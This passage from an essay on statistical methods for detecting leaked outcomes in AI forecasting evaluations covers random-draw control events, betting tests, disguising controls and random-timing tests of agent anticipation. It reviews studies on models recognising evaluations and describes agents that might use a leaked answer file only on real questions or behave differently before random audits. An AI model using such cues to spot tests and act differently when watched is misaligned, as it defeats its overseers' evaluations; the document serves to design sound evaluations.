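Researchers have made a similar change to privacy audits. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), Mahloujifar and colleagues group the canaries into sets, train on one randomly chosen canary from each set, and have the auditor guess which one was used. They found that this gives better estimates of privacy than having the auditor guess separately whether each canary was included. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the improvement as empirical, for auditors who can see the inner workings of training.

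The advantage of a long word list over coin tosses depends on the leak revealing the whole outcome. If the leak reveals only which half of the list contains the word, the model's chance of naming the word rises from 1/1024 to 1/512. With a 1% leak of this kind, the number of hits would hardly change. Coin tosses would be no worse at detecting such a leak, since identifying the half gives as much information as the result of one toss.

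Questions with 1,024 possible answers also look different from yes-or-no questions about real events. One solution is to attach the words to the real questions, as suggested earlier with "apple" or "orange", but draw them from the full list.

### Betting against the draw

The tests so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of events in advance. A researcher who wants to look at the results along the way can use a test based on betting. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing a claimed probability by betting play money against it at the odds it implies. Multiplying the money by a large factor is evidence against the claim. A factor of 5 might merit attention, and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive.

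For control events, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets according to the model's forecasts. After each event, the researcher multiplies the capital by the probability the model gave to what happened, divided by the true probability of what happened:

- if the outcome is "yes", by *f*/*p*
- if the outcome is "no", by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)

On a fair coin, a forecast of 0.6 multiplies the capital by 1.2 if the outcome is "yes" and by 0.8 if it is "no". Without a leak, the expected factor is *p* × *f*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*) = 1 whatever the forecast *f*, where *p* is the probability of "yes".

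The final capital is a likelihood ratio: it compares how probable the outcomes were according to the model with how probable they were according to the draw. Its logarithm is

Σ [log(probability the model gave to what happened) − log(true probability of what happened)]

Each of the two parts is a logarithmic score, another strictly proper score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to the statistician I. J. Good. Logarithms are useful here because successive gains multiply. Without a leak, the average capital stays at 1, but the logarithm of the capital falls on average whenever the model states a probability other than *p*. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to one side of every coin toss, its capital typically shrinks by about 40% per event, and the average stays at 1 only because of a very small chance of a very large gain.

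The betting test also penalizes overconfidence. A model that gives 0.9 to each pick and gets 230 out of 400 right ends with 1.8²³⁰ × 0.2¹⁷⁰ times its starting capital, which is practically zero. If it gives a probability of 1 to an outcome that doesn't happen, its capital drops to exactly zero and stays there.

The researcher can avoid this by betting on the model's picks with a fixed, moderate probability instead of using its stated forecasts. The best choice depends on the size of the leak. With 230 hits in 400, the results are:

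| Probability bet on each pick | Leak for which this is the best bet | Final capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 55 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 55 |
| 0.65 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.0001 |

A researcher who doesn't know the size of the leak can divide the starting capital among several bets. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this the method of mixtures. With a quarter of the capital on each of the last four bets in the table, the total is about 28.

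The table also shows why a low p-value isn't evidence for every size of leak. A score of 230 is much higher than luck would usually produce, but it is too low for a 30% leak, which would produce about 260 hits. It also barely supports a 1% leak, which would add only two hits on average. Shafer gives similar examples, including one where the p-value is just below 0.05 but the result fits the original hypothesis better than the alternative.

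The researcher can use the same calculation to plan the test. Shafer defines the implied target as the capital a bet can be expected to reach, based on the average logarithm, if its alternative is true. For 400 coin tosses, a 10% leak and a bet of 0.55, the implied target is about 7.4. A target of 20 would require about 600 tosses.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, argues that betting scores need a justification connected with the aims of the study, since there are infinitely many possible bets. He particularly objects to Shafer's formula for converting p-values into betting scores, 1/√(p-value) − 1, for which he finds no justification. The formula would give about 24 for the score of 230. For control events, each bet in the table corresponds to a leak of a definite size, which largely meets Greenland's demand for a justification. He also wants examples in which the assumptions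 behind the probabilities are uncertain, but a properly made random draw is meant to remove that uncertainty.

### Checking after every event

False alarms from repeated checks are an old and common problem. Ramdas and colleagues note that in 1940 the mathematician William Feller saw researchers of extrasensory perception sampling until they got a significant result. In a later survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

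The betting test allows continuous checking because of a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the capital starts at 1, never falls below zero, and changes only through fair bets, then

P(the capital ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

A researcher who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even if they check after every event and the number of events is unlimited. Suppose the researcher stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 20. Every bet is fair when the model is uninformed, so the expected final capital is at most 1. The capital can't fall below zero, so if more than 5% of uninformed models finished with at least 20, the average would be above 1.

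This lets the researcher stop early when the leak is large. If 30% of the outcomes leak and the researcher bets 0.6 on each pick, the capital will typically reach 20 after about 75 events, and the other 325 are unnecessary. But if the betting test runs its full length, it has less power than a test with a fixed number of events. A one-sided test planned for exactly 400 coin tosses signals a leak at 217 hits, while a researcher who bets 0.55 on each pick needs 225 hits to end with a capital of 20.

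The researcher can also change the bet during the test, or add events because the first results look suspicious. These changes are legitimate because each new bet is fair, given everything that has happened so far. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality doesn't by itself permit them. The researcher must therefore choose each bet before seeing its outcome, which with a sealed draw means opening the outcomes one at a time. The researcher must also carry the capital forward instead of starting again at 1 after a bad run.

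Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use these methods to estimate which of two forecasters has the better average score. They make no assumptions about how the forecasts or outcomes are produced, and their conclusions remain valid even if the results are checked continuously as they come in. In one example, they compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 25,165 baseball games with probabilities based on Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds did better on average over most of the period.

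That comparison isn't suitable for finding leaks, however. A program that always states 0.5 would get a much better Brier score than the overconfident model with 230 hits. The researcher needs to know whether the model's forecasts are associated with the outcomes, not whether the model forecasts better than the coin.

### Leaks that come in clusters

A leak often reveals a group of outcomes at once, for example when an agent opens a file. Suppose the researcher stores the 400 coin tosses in 20 files of 20, and each file has a 10% chance of leaking completely. The model will average 220 hits, the same as if a 10% leak were spread evenly over the tosses, but the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 16, and the chance that no file leaks is 12%. The power of a one-sided test of total hits falls from about 64% to about 57%.

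A test that looks for clusters does much better. An uninformed model gets at least 17 out of 20 right in a given file about once in 780 attempts. If the researcher reports a leak when any of the 20 files reaches that score, the risk of a false alarm is about 2.5%. The test will detect leakage whenever at least one file leaks, so its power is about 88%. The researcher has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because searching all possible groups of 20 will always find some with perfect scores.

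Clustered leaks don't increase the risk of a false alarm if each event has its own independent draw. The risk does increase if the researcher counts every answer as independent when one draw decides several questions or the model answers the same question several times. Suppose the model answers each of the 400 questions ten times and gets 2,100 of the 4,000 answers right. Treating the answers as independent gives a *z*-score of 3.2. But if the model always repeats its first answer, it got 210 of the 400 questions right, and the correct *z*-score is 1.0.

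Miller shows that this kind of mistake can matter in ordinary tests of language models. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. *evalci* (2026), a free software package, includes this correction and others for tests of language models.

For control events, the researcher doesn't have to estimate the correction from the data. For each draw, add up *f* − *p* over all the answers that depend on it and call the total *W*. The leakage statistic and its variance are then

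*T* = Σ *W*(*o* − *p*) and *V* = Σ *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)

with one term for each draw instead of one for each answer. If the model varies its answers to a question at random, they partly cancel out in *W*, and the formula takes this into account automatically.

### Testing many models

If the researcher tests 20 models, one of them may get a high score by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), for example, divides a 5% risk among five canaries, so each gets 1%.

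An uninformed model has about a 0.16% chance of predicting at least 230 of 400 coin tosses correctly. If 230 is the best score among 20 models, the corrected p-value is 20 × 0.16%, or about 3%, which is still significant at the 5% level. With 50 models, it rises to about 8% and the result is no longer significant. The correction also increases the number of events needed. To detect a hit rate of 55% with 80% power in a one-sided test, a researcher needs about 620 coin tosses for one model but about 1,330 for each of 20 models.

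The Bonferroni correction is valid even if all the models are tested on the same draws. But then, like the radio listeners, models that tend to make similar guesses can score high together by chance, so three related models with 230 hits each may be little more convincing than one. Giving each model its own draws avoids this problem.

Shafer explains the correction in terms of bets. A scientist who stakes one dollar on each of 20 tests, loses 19 times and wins 20 dollars once has only broken even. Similarly, the researcher can divide the starting capital equally among the 20 models. If the total ever reaches 20 times the starting capital, at least one model probably had information about the outcomes. To conclude that a particular model did, the researcher should require its own share to grow by a factor of 400. The share of the model with 230 hits grew by a factor of only 28, although the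 model passes the Bonferroni test based on p-values.

Testing one model in several ways requires the same correction. A researcher who calculates *T*, counts the hits, examines the confident answers separately and looks for clusters has four chances of a false alarm. The plan should name one of these as the main test or divide the 5% among them.

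## Disguising control events among real questions

These scoring methods work best if a leak affects the control events as much as the real questions. That may not happen if the model can tell which events are controls. A model that sees a question about a coin toss can answer 50% without searching the web or trying to recall anything. The control then doesn't test the process the researcher wants to check.

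Suppose a faulty date filter reveals the answers to 30% of the questions the model looks up. If the model looks up all 400 control events, it will get about 260 right. But if it recognizes 320 of them as coin tosses and picks a side without searching, it will find only about 24 outcomes and get about 212 right. A one-sided test that signals a leak at 217 hits would miss this leak about two times in three, although the filter still reveals 30% of the answers to the real questions. Similarly, an agent that has opened the answer file could use it only for the real questions.

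Control events should be disguised from the researcher's staff too. For example, the assistant who asked for new versions of badly formatted wrong answers might have been more careful with questions marked as controls.

### How well models recognize tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had nine models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarize that study in *EvalDetectBench* and report a newer one with 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five either-or questions about each transcript. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from ordinary use, with ties counting as half. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76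 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best results in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

Some tests are even easier to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify individual transcripts. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

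Models are much worse at telling real material from simulated material when the tasks match. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used a coding agent, and simulated new sessions with the same tasks. When models had to pick the simulated session from a pair containing one of each, the best was right 62% of the time and most were right less than half the time. But when the simulated sessions gave the model opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model could tell them apart from the real ones. The simulation was equally realistic in both cases, so the models probably recognised these sessions by their unusual tasks.

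A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of six models' internal activity could distinguish tests from ordinary use, although the models rarely mentioned the difference.

In a forecasting test, however, the model can know that it is being tested, as long as it can't tell the control events from the real questions. These studies don't directly measure whether models can tell the two apart, but they suggest that the control events have to match the real questions in format, writing style and subject matter.

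### Three sources of disguised outcomes

Researchers can use lotteries that institutions already run, the final digits of official figures, or specially written pairs of questions.

| Source | Odds | Type of test | Likely giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional lottery | Exact if the draw is fair and the rules are simple | Live | The event is openly a lottery |
| Final digit | Approximately even, after checks | Live or backtest | People rarely ask about final digits |
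| Matched pair | Exact | Live or backtest | Invented subjects have no history on the web |

### Lotteries that institutions already run

Institutions use random draws to arrange tournaments, allocate housing and visas, and assign court cases to judges. These draws are real events that appear in the news and that the researcher doesn't control. A live test can include draws that haven't happened yet, while past draws serve as controls for training data.

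The odds are often more complicated than they look. A tournament draw may keep strong teams apart, a visa lottery may give some applicants a second chance, and a court may leave out judges who have a conflict of interest. In San Francisco's housing lotteries, every applicant first gets a random rank, according to the City of San Francisco's *Learn how MOHCD runs affordable housing lotteries*. The city then reorders the list by preference categories, and under city guidance a whole household moves up if one member qualifies. The odds are therefore known for a question about the original rank, but not for one about who gets an apartment.

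Some ballот rules make the answer to a question certain before the draw. *Ballot results released for Wang Fuk Court special sales flat selection*, in The Standard, reports that officials held separate ballots for two batches of owners at a Hong Kong estate who had agreed to sell their homes to the government. Owners who had accepted the offer by 30 June were in the first batch. Anyone who knew two owners' acceptance dates might therefore know which would choose a new flat first, whatever numbers were drawn.

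### A housing-lottery question in full

Hong Kong's Home Ownership Scheme sells subsidized flats. On 10 July 2026, officials held a ballot to decide the order in which applicants could choose them. According to a press release from the Hong Kong government (2026), the order depends on the last two digits of each application number and on extra ballot numbers that some applicants have.

The odds may not be even for a question such as "Will Ms. Chan, whose application number ends in 28, choose a flat before Mr. Lee, whose number ends in 82?" Under the Hong Kong Housing Authority's *Sale of Green Form Subsidised Home Ownership Scheme Flats 2025*, which covers a related scheme, people who failed to buy a flat in the last two sales get an extra ballot number, and the better of their two numbers counts. If only Mr. Lee has an extra number, he has a 2/3 chance of holding the best of the three different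 numbers. Family applicants and one-person households also have separate quotas. In the 2024 sale, officials checked eligibility only after the draw, according to the Authority's *Sale of Home Ownership Scheme Flats 2024*.

The researcher should therefore ask only about the draw:

- **Question:** In the ballot for the Sale of Home Ownership Scheme Flats 2025, will the number 28 come before the number 82?
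- **Background:** The ballot takes place on 10 July 2026. It determines the priority of applicants by the last two digits of their application numbers.
- **Deadline for forecasts:** 9 July 2026, 23:59 Hong Kong time.
- **Resolution:** The official ballot result decides the answer. If officials don't publish one by 31 July, the question is void.

If the ballot is fair, the probability is exactly one half, because every order with 28 before 82 has an equally likely counterpart with the two numbers swapped. The deadline is in Hong Kong time because midnight in New York came after the draw. Voiding the question if there is no result is safe here because the officials don't know the forecasts.

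According to The Standard's *New Home Ownership Scheme ballot drawn* (2026), the first ten numbers were 06, 28, 63, 29, 81, 16, 22, 60, 18 and 89. The number 28 came second and 82 was not among the first ten, so the answer is "yes". A model that had forecast 0.62 would add (0.62 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.06 to the leakage statistic *T*.

The researcher can pair this with a real question in similar words: "In the Sale of Home Ownership Scheme Flats 2025, will flat selection begin before 1 November 2026?" A forecaster could estimate this from earlier sales and official announcements. The Standard's *Well-connected Kai Yeung Court draws buyers as HOS sales begin* (2026) reports that selection began on 21 October, so the answer is also "yes".

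One ballot can supply many control events. If the researcher divides the 100 possible endings into 50 separate pairs, the orders within the pairs are equivalent to 50 independent coin tosses, because swapping the numbers in any pair gives another equally likely order. But 50 questions of this kind would stand out, and a single web page could reveal all the answers.

A model that already has information about the scheme will also identify the question as a lottery and may answer 50%. Otherwise, it has to look the scheme up, which at least sends the question through the search tool.

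### Final digits of official figures

The final digit of a large count, such as the number of passengers at an airport last month, is hard to predict even for someone who knows the total to within a few percent. *The value of the last digit* proves that final digits are approximately uniform for quantities with a continuous distribution. The approximation gets worse as the forecaster's estimate gets more precise. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the most likely final digit has a probability of at most about 10.1%. With a standard deviation of 3, the maximum is about 13.4%.

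Rates with one decimal place are therefore unsuitable. If the unemployment rate was 4.3% last month, a forecaster has good reason to expect the next one to end in 2, 3 or 4.

People who make up or estimate numbers also tend to favor certain final digits. Officials who estimate a missing count, for example, may round it to the nearest ten. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* describes a retracted paper in which final digits were significantly uneven in a column of numbers that lacked supporting records, but not in the columns that had them.

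The researcher should test past figures from the same source first. Suppose that 80 of 500 figures end in 0 and the others are spread evenly over the remaining nine digits. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected count of 50, each divided by 50:

30²/50 + 9 × 3.33²/50 ≈ 20

With ten possible digits, chance would produce a value this high less than 2% of the time. The excess of zeros also makes about 53% of the figures even, so a forecaster who always says "even" would get about 213 out of 400 right.

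A document from Mexico's Federal Electoral Tribunal suggests several tests because each is sensitive to different irregularities. One compares the average final digit with 4.5, the expected average if all ten digits are equally likely. But if half the figures end in 4 and half in 5, the average is also 4.5, so this test would miss a pattern that the chi-square test would detect. The researcher should also leave out figures that have appeared in a preliminary release or that someone could calculate from a published total.

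A question that asks for the exact number of passengers can hide a control better than one that asks whether the number will be odd, which a model would probably notice is strange. The answer is then scored twice. The size of the error measures forecasting skill, and the final digit serves as the control. An uninformed model will match the final digit about 10% of the time, even if it always answers in round thousands. Over 400 figures, it will get about 40 matches, with a standard deviation of 6. A model that has seen 10% of the exact figures will get about 76.

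A control that is part of a real question, such as the final digit of an airport's passenger count, needs no disguise, and its outcome is usually stored in the same place as the real answer. But newspapers often round such figures. A model that has read that an airport had "about 1.2 million passengers" has a leaked answer to the real question but no information about the final digit.

### Matched pairs

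The researcher can also write real questions and control events in pairs that share a template, source and length, and determine the answers to the controls by random draw.

Small differences in style can reveal which questions are controls. Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like one another's transcripts from ordinary use seemed. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. If people write the real questions and a language model writes the controls, a forecaster may be able to tell them apart by style alone.

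Length can be just as revealing. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customer-service chats at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real chats and 22% of the simulated ones.

Unusual content should appear in both the controls and the real questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a comparison set of 30 real sessions that deliberately includes ten where an agent misbehaves, so that misbehavior alone doesn't identify a test. Similarly, if all the controls concern obscure organizations, some of the real questions should too.

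An even better method is to choose the controls at random after writing all the questions. Suppose a museum has to make 40 small decisions, such as which of two paintings to hang in the entrance hall. The researcher writes a question about each decision, and a secret draw then picks 20 for the museum to settle by tossing a coin. The curator makes the other 20 decisions as usual, so a model with information about the curator's taste can forecast them. Nobody can pick out the controls from the wording, because the wording was final before the controls were chosen.

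This needs a cooperative institution and decisions that don't matter much. For a backtest, the researcher could do the same with an invented world, where a simulation with learnable rules decides half of the events and sealed coin tosses decide the rest. The model must not have access to the open web. If the test also includes questions about the real world, a web search would immediately reveal which subjects are invented, because it would find no trace of them.

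### Testing the disguise

Before the main test, the researcher should check whether models and people can pick out the controls. The researcher can show a judge one real question and one control, in random order, and ask which is the control. A judge who only guesses will be right 50% of the time. As with leaked outcomes, if a judge recognizes some of the controls and guesses the rest, the share it recognizes is twice its accuracy, minus 1. The best model in the study by Souly and colleagues scored 62%, which would correspond to recognizing the control in 24% of the pairs.

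Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report the opposite figure in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Their realism win rate is how often the judge finds the simulated transcript more realistic than the real one. It was only 1–14% for ordinary simulated tests and 6–26% after they revised each step with feedback from the model being tested. Williams and colleagues got much closer to 50% with a narrower comparison, in which a judge saw the same coding session with a real ending and a simulated one. The simulated ending won 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after the program that imitated the agent's tools could access, among other things, the original session and the matching code.

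A win rate far above 50% is also a bad sign, because it means the judge can tell the two kinds apart but has mixed up which is which.

The judges should include the model that will take the test, other strong models, and people who know the subject. At Nubank, seven experts classified 50 real and 50 simulated chats one at a time. They were right about 84% of the real chats and 70% of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher should also train a simple classifier on labeled examples. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that such a classifier told real from simulated users with 95–99% accuracy or slightly better, depending on the simulator.

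Failing to beat 50% in a small sample proves little. A researcher might accept the controls only if the whole 95% confidence interval for each judge's accuracy lies below 60%. With about 200 pairs, a judge who is guessing has an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

Researchers who rewrite questions because a judge has spotted them will end up with questions that fool that judge, so they need fresh questions for the sorting task that measures how well the disguise works. Instructions for the judge also need to be tested on questions that weren't used to develop them. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model on a fifth of their transcripts and validated this method on held-out transcripts. For the example backtest, the researcher could write 700 control events and randomly assign 100 to improving the wording, 200 to the final sorting task and 400 to the backtest.

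A judge that is looking for controls will probably find more of them than a model that is forecasting, so the sorting task tends to overstate the problem. It could also understate the problem if models don't answer such questions honestly, which Li and colleagues point out nobody has tested. The researcher should also compare how the model handles real questions and controls during the main test. If it runs six searches for a typical real question and one for a typical control, the disguise has failed, even if the judges couldn't pick out the controls.

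### Costs and limits of disguise

Plausible wording can lead a model to make confident but baseless forecasts. In the earlier example of the invented chess match, an 80% forecast for the stronger player is reasonable if the forecaster doesn't know that a coin toss decides the result. The researcher shouldn't count this as overconfidence or include it in the model's published score. Such forecasts don't cause false alarms about leaks, and hiding the coin toss can't raise the chance level because it only removes information.

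But confident guesses make leaks harder to detect. Suppose a model has seen 20 of the 400 outcomes and gives each a probability of 0.95. If it answers 0.5 to everything else, the *z*-score for *T* is about 4.5. If the background leads it to answer 0.8 or 0.2 to the other 380, the *z*-score drops to about 1.5. The background should therefore favor neither side.

Invented background can also mislead people. A made-up report of a factory closure may circulate without its context, and a web crawler may collect it for the training data of later models. Real events settled by a coin toss, like the museum's paintings, avoid this problem. A researcher who needs fiction should keep it in a closed collection, avoid real people and alarming subjects such as epidemics and bank failures, and label it once the test is over. The files can also contain a unique string that lets developers filter them out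 of training data. Researchers should tell human forecasters beforehand that random draws decide some of the questions, but not which ones. Applicants in a real housing lottery may badly need the homes, so questions should be about numbers rather than named people.

A disguise can also make the odds uncertain, which defeats the purpose of the control. Suppose the researcher uses final digits and can establish only that the probability of an even number is between 48% and 52%. A forecaster who knows which side is favored could expect up to 208 hits out of 400. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the researcher has to raise the threshold from 217 to 225 hits, which lowers the chance of detecting a 10% leak from about 64% to about 33%.

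Ahlqvist and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. When they made their simulated tests more realistic, the tests focused less closely on the behavior they were meant to examine. If a researcher must choose between a better disguise and exact odds, I would keep the exact odds. A control that the model recognizes may miss a leak, but one with unknown odds can also make a forecaster appear to have cheated when it hasn't.

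## Random timing as a test of anticipatory action

An AI agent may act as if it expected something without ever stating a forecast. The agent in the first section, for example, backs up a company's files shortly before simulated breakdowns. If a random draw decides when the breakdowns happen, an agent with no inside information can't time its backups to match them. But the researcher has to choose the schedule carefully, because timing that looks random is often partly predictable.

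### Constant hazard

The hazard is the probability that an event happens at the next step, given that it hasn't happened yet. The table compares the hazard for three ways of scheduling breakdowns an average of 50 steps apart.

| Schedule | At the start | After 49 quiet steps | After 90 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakdown every 50 steps | 0% | 100% | – |
| Each wait drawn evenly from 1 to 99 steps | 1% | 2% | 11% |
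| A 2% chance at every step | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With a fixed schedule, the agent can predict the breakdown just by counting steps. With random waits of up to 99 steps, it can still learn that a breakdown becomes more likely the longer it waits. After 90 steps without a breakdown, only nine possible waits remain, and the breakdown is on average five steps away.

If an event has a 2% chance of occurring at each step, the average wait *m* is 50 steps, however long the agent has already waited. The agent always waits at least one step, and with a probability of 0.98 the event doesn't occur and the average remaining wait is still *m*. So *m* = 1 + 0.98*m*, which gives *m* = 50.

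Under this schedule, about half of the waits between breakdowns end within 35 steps, and about 13% last more than 100. If the researcher evened out the waits by forcing a breakdown after 200 quiet steps, or by preventing two in quick succession, the agent could learn when a breakdown is certain or impossible.

### Waiting periods and catch trials

Psychologists have studied this problem in experiments where a person gets a warning signal, waits, and responds as fast as possible when a target appears. Los, Kruijne and Meeter (2014), in *Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation*, consider a target that can appear at four equally likely moments. Its hazard is 1/4 at the first moment, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. People typically respond faster after longer waits, as if they were becoming more prepared. When shorter waits are just common enough to keep the hazard constant, reaction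 times are roughly the same for all waits.

People form expectations even when the hazard is constant. They respond slowly to an early target if they had a long wait on the previous trial, even though the waits are independent. Bausenhart and Ulrich (2026), in *What is prepared in temporal preparation?*, also describe recent evidence that reaction times follow the overall probability of each waiting time more closely than the hazard. These findings matter for theories of how people prepare, but they don't affect a test of foreknowledge, because under a constant hazard people's expectations can't be right more often than chance.

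Some experiments include catch trials, in which the target never appears. *Minimal Self and Timing Disorders in Schizophrenia* describes a task in which the target appears after either 400 or 1,000 milliseconds. Without catch trials, and if both delays are equally common, a person who has seen nothing at 400 milliseconds knows the target will come at 1,000. If 25% of trials are catch trials, the hazard at 1,000 milliseconds drops from 100% to 60%. Catch trials weaken the tendency to respond faster after a longer wait, but the hazard still rises from 37.5% at 400 milliseconds to 60% at 1,000.

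### Fixed and random rewards

Animals also learn when to expect a reward. On a fixed-interval schedule, an animal gets food for its first response after a set time, such as 60 seconds. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* describes how the animal usually pauses after each reward, then responds faster and faster as the interval runs out.

Varying the intervals makes responding steadier, but its rate may still rise as each interval goes on. Catania and Reynolds (1968), in *A quantitative analysis of the responding maintained by interval schedules of reinforcement*, studied pigeons pecking a key on schedules that ranged from one fixed interval to many different ones. According to *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, they found that responding increased with time even within variable intervals. This is likely in part because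 experimenters often take the intervals from an evenly spaced list. With intervals of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds in random order, the hazard (the chance that the interval ends at a given time if it hasn't ended already) rises from 1/5 at 20 seconds to 1 at 100 seconds.

A random-interval schedule avoids this by giving the reward the same chance of becoming available every second. If that chance is *r*, the average wait is 1/*r* seconds, as *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* explains. In the mouse experiments from *Opposing roles for striatonigral and striatopallidal neurons in dorsolateral striatum*, a lever had a 1 in 60 chance of becoming active each second, which gave an average of 60 seconds between rewards.

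### Rescorla's truly random control

To show that an animal has learned that a tone predicts an electric shock, an experimenter needs a comparison in which the tone predicts nothing. A popular method was to present both tones and shocks, but never close together. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, objected that this teaches the animal that the tone signals a period without shocks. He proposed a "truly random" control, in which tones and shocks occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. An experimenter can arrange this by scheduling the tones and shocks with two independent random timers.

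*Associative Learning of Stimuli Paired and Unpaired With Reinforcement* reports that after truly random training, rats startle equally with and without the signal. But after training in which the signal and the punishment never occur together, they startle less when the signal is present.

Rescorla used dogs to test a possible objection to his control, that its chance pairings are enough to teach an animal to fear the tone. One group got shocks at random times, whether or not a tone had just sounded. The other group had the same schedule, but a switch blocked every shock that didn't fall within 30 seconds after the start of a tone. The first group therefore had as many pairings of tone and shock as the second, but the tone predicted shocks only for the second. When Rescorla later played the tones during a task in which the dogs had learned to avoid shocks, the tones had little effect on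 the first group but made the second group respond faster, a sign of fear.

In a later study, *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla varied how often shocks came with and without a tone. When the two probabilities were equal, the animals learned no fear of the tone, though they may still have been afraid. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, notes that when signals and shocks are unrelated, the whole setting becomes frightening. An agent that has experienced random breakdowns may likewise become more careful at all times, without knowing when the next one will come.

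### A test for an AI agent

The researcher can combine these methods into a test for an AI agent. The design proposed here uses a trigger, which is any event whose timing the random draw decides, such as a breakdown:

1. Before the test, write down exactly which behavior counts. For example, a backup might count only if the agent starts a full copy of a listed set of files.
2. Fix the hazard and decide when the test will end.
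3. At each step, record what the agent does before revealing whether a trigger happens at the next step.

A researcher who chooses the behavior from 40 kinds of action after seeing the data can expect about two of them to reach the 5% level by chance.

The same design works for random audits. Suppose an agent processes invoices, and an accountant has a 2% chance of reviewing each one. The researcher could test whether the agent is more likely to add up a total twice on the invoice just before a reviewed one. This requires records for every invoice, not only the reviewed ones. Chance alone must also decide which invoices the accountant reviews. If the accountant picks an invoice because the previous one looked untidy, the agent's behavior influences the audits and can appear to anticipate them.

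Steps of unequal length cause another problem. Suppose the computer has a 2% chance of drawing a breakdown each second, a backup takes five seconds, and other actions take one. A breakdown will interrupt about 10% of backups but only 2% of other actions, because backups take longer. Drawing once per step, after the agent has finished its action, avoids this.

### The anticipation statistic

Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the agent makes a backup at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *d*ₜ₊₁ be 1 if a breakdown happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and let *h* be the hazard. The anticipation statistic is

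*A* = Σ *x*ₜ(*d*ₜ₊₁ − *h*)

Each backup followed immediately by a breakdown adds 1 − *h*, and every other backup subtracts *h*. If the behavior is a quantity, such as the number of files copied, *x*ₜ can be that number instead.

Suppose the hazard is 2%, breakdowns happen at steps 31 and 70, and the agent makes four backups:

| Step of the backup | Breakdown at the next step? | Contribution to *A* |
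|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | −0.02 |
| 30 | Yes | +0.98 |
| 31 | No | −0.02 |
| 48 | No | −0.02 |

The total is 0.92. The breakdown at step 70 contributes nothing because the agent made no backup at step 69.

For an uninformed agent, *A* averages zero whatever the agent's habits, for the same reason that the leakage statistic *T* does. The variance of *A* is the sum of *x*ₜ²*h*(1 − *h*). If only one of four backups comes just before a breakdown, that is weak evidence of anticipation, so the researcher continues until the agent has made 100 backups. About two of these should come just before a breakdown by chance.

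If the number is six, *A* is 4 and its standard deviation is 1.4, so *z* is about 2.9. The normal distribution gives a score this high a probability of about 0.2%, but it is a poor approximation when so few hits are expected. The exact binomial probability is about 1.5%. With forecasts made without feedback, the researcher can redraw the breakdowns afterwards and keep the agent's actions. That shouldn't be done here, because the agent saw the breakdowns and may have changed its behavior in response. The binomial calculation is valid even if the agent's behavior changed, provided the test stops after a fixed number of backups.

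Rare triggers have the same advantage as long word lists, because few hits happen by chance. If 5% of the backups happened because the agent knew a breakdown was coming at the next step, a test with a threshold of six hits would detect this about 70% of the time.

An agent that has found the schedule might not wait until the last step to make a backup. To catch backups made up to five steps ahead, the researcher can replace *x*ₜ with the number of backups in the five steps up to and including *t*. The average is still zero, but the researcher has to choose the number of steps in advance. The variance formula still works with the new *x*ₜ, but the binomial calculation doesn't.

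### Readiness, reactions and timing cues

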